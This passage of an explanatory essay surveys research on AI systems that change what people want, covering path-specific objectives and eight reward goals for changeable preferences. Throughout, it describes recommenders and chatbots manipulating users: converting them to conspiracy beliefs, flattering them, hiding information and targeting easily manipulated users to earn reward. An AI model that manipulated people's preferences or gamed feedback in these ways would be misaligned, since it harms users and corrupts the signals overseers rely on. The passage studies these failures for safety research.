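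The overseers have to estimate what people would have wanted if the assistant had not acted. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy, assuming a typical pattern of change, or freezing the wants at their starting value. The objective combines these wants with the circumstances that follow from the assistant's action. Except for effects over a single step, even a perfect experiment can't measure that combination, because nobody ever experiences those circumstances while having those wants.

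The objective also gives the assistant no credit for changes that Marta would welcome. Someone who gets over a fear of flying is better off, and most of the benefit comes from a change in her mind. A hedonist would find it perverse to reward the assistant for driving her to the airport by a longer route but not for easing her fear. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what is delicate is ethically complicated.

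### Influence without a motive

An AI with no incentive to change people can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path 1 point, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary program pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A program with a path-specific objective chooses its route as if the person would stay in place, so it takes the long path. But if it sometimes acts at random, it may push the person in by accident, and it will then take the short path, which is now clear.

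The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world can withstand actions not aimed at it, which Farquhar and colleagues call being stable. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right places but survives fumbling or even being used as a mallet.

Their simulation of a recommender system covers a case without stability. It assumes that users become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. Removing the system's credit for changed preferences slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. The drift continued, though, because an accurate system keeps showing people what they already like, which makes them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

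Marta might lose interest in moving house just because the assistant is good company in the evenings. The assistant would then have caused her inertia without anyone intending it, and her not using the undo option would be as ambiguous a sign of satisfaction as before.

Removing the incentive still makes the secondary signals more useful. An assistant with no stake in the survey has no reason to work out which people are easiest to coach, or to turn to Marta's sister when her report lags behind. Its accidental effects may distort several signals at once, but they won't keep changing in response to whatever the overseers check next, so the overseers have a better chance of measuring the distortion once and correcting for it.

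### Eight standards for a person who changes

The methods so far try to keep an AI from influencing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers what the AI should aim for if it will influence those wants anyway. It compares eight possible goals, which differ in whose wants are used to judge each step.

| Goal | Wants used to judge each step | Main weakness |
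|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Gives even freer rein to influence |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Often leaves the AI little to do |
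| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. A recommender that maximizes clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgments of its finished answers is closer to final reward, and it gives the chatbot a reason to win people over by flattering them or hiding information.

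Real-time reward is an example of a goal that permits too much. Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will become a believer and want more. Under his original wants, each step without conspiracy theories is worth 10 points and each step with them is worth −100. Under a believer's wants, those values are −100 and 100.

| Plan for three steps | Bob's wants at each step | Original wants throughout | Believer's wants throughout |
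|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always show them | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |

Real-time reward uses the first column of numbers, so the recommender converts Bob. Over only two steps, leaving him alone would earn a reward of 20 and converting him would earn 0, which suggests limiting how far ahead an AI plans. But a short horizon makes other kinds of influence more attractive. Clickbait, for example, earns clicks today but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead accounts for that loss.

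Unambiguous improvement errs the other way. It allows a plan only if every set of wants the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

value of the plan by wants θ ≥ value of doing nothing by wants θ, for every θ

Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing plan is better by some wants and no worse by any others. For Bob, every step with a conspiracy theory lowers the score by 110 points by his original wants, so the rule never allows the recommender to show him one. That seems right, but the paper's second example has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. The rule forbids this nudge too, so she doesn't exercise.

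Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No goal defined only by the numbers can produce both results, because the numbers are identical in the two cases. This argument is stronger than the list of eight weaknesses because it also applies to goals of this kind that nobody has thought of yet.

Having the AI pursue what the person originally wanted doesn't solve the problem either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI with this goal persuades him to become a poet and keeps him in that life.

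This work is all theoretical, and the examples prove only that each goal can fail, not how often it would. Experiments have begun to support the concern about influence. Later in 2024, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to identify the few users it could manipulate. The o3 results suggest that training can also make a model more sensitive to whatever appears to earn a reward. Neither experiment tested the cautious goals, which would require an AI with complete information about the wants a person could develop.

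The paper acknowledges that its model has no direct way to represent what people think about being influenced, and their views on this may be the difference between the two stories. Diana might have hired the trainer to get her off the couch, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. An assistant that changed people's wants only at their request could help Diana and leave Bob alone. It would also have left Marta's wants alone unless she had asked. Its makers would have to make sure it gained nothing by persuading her to ask.
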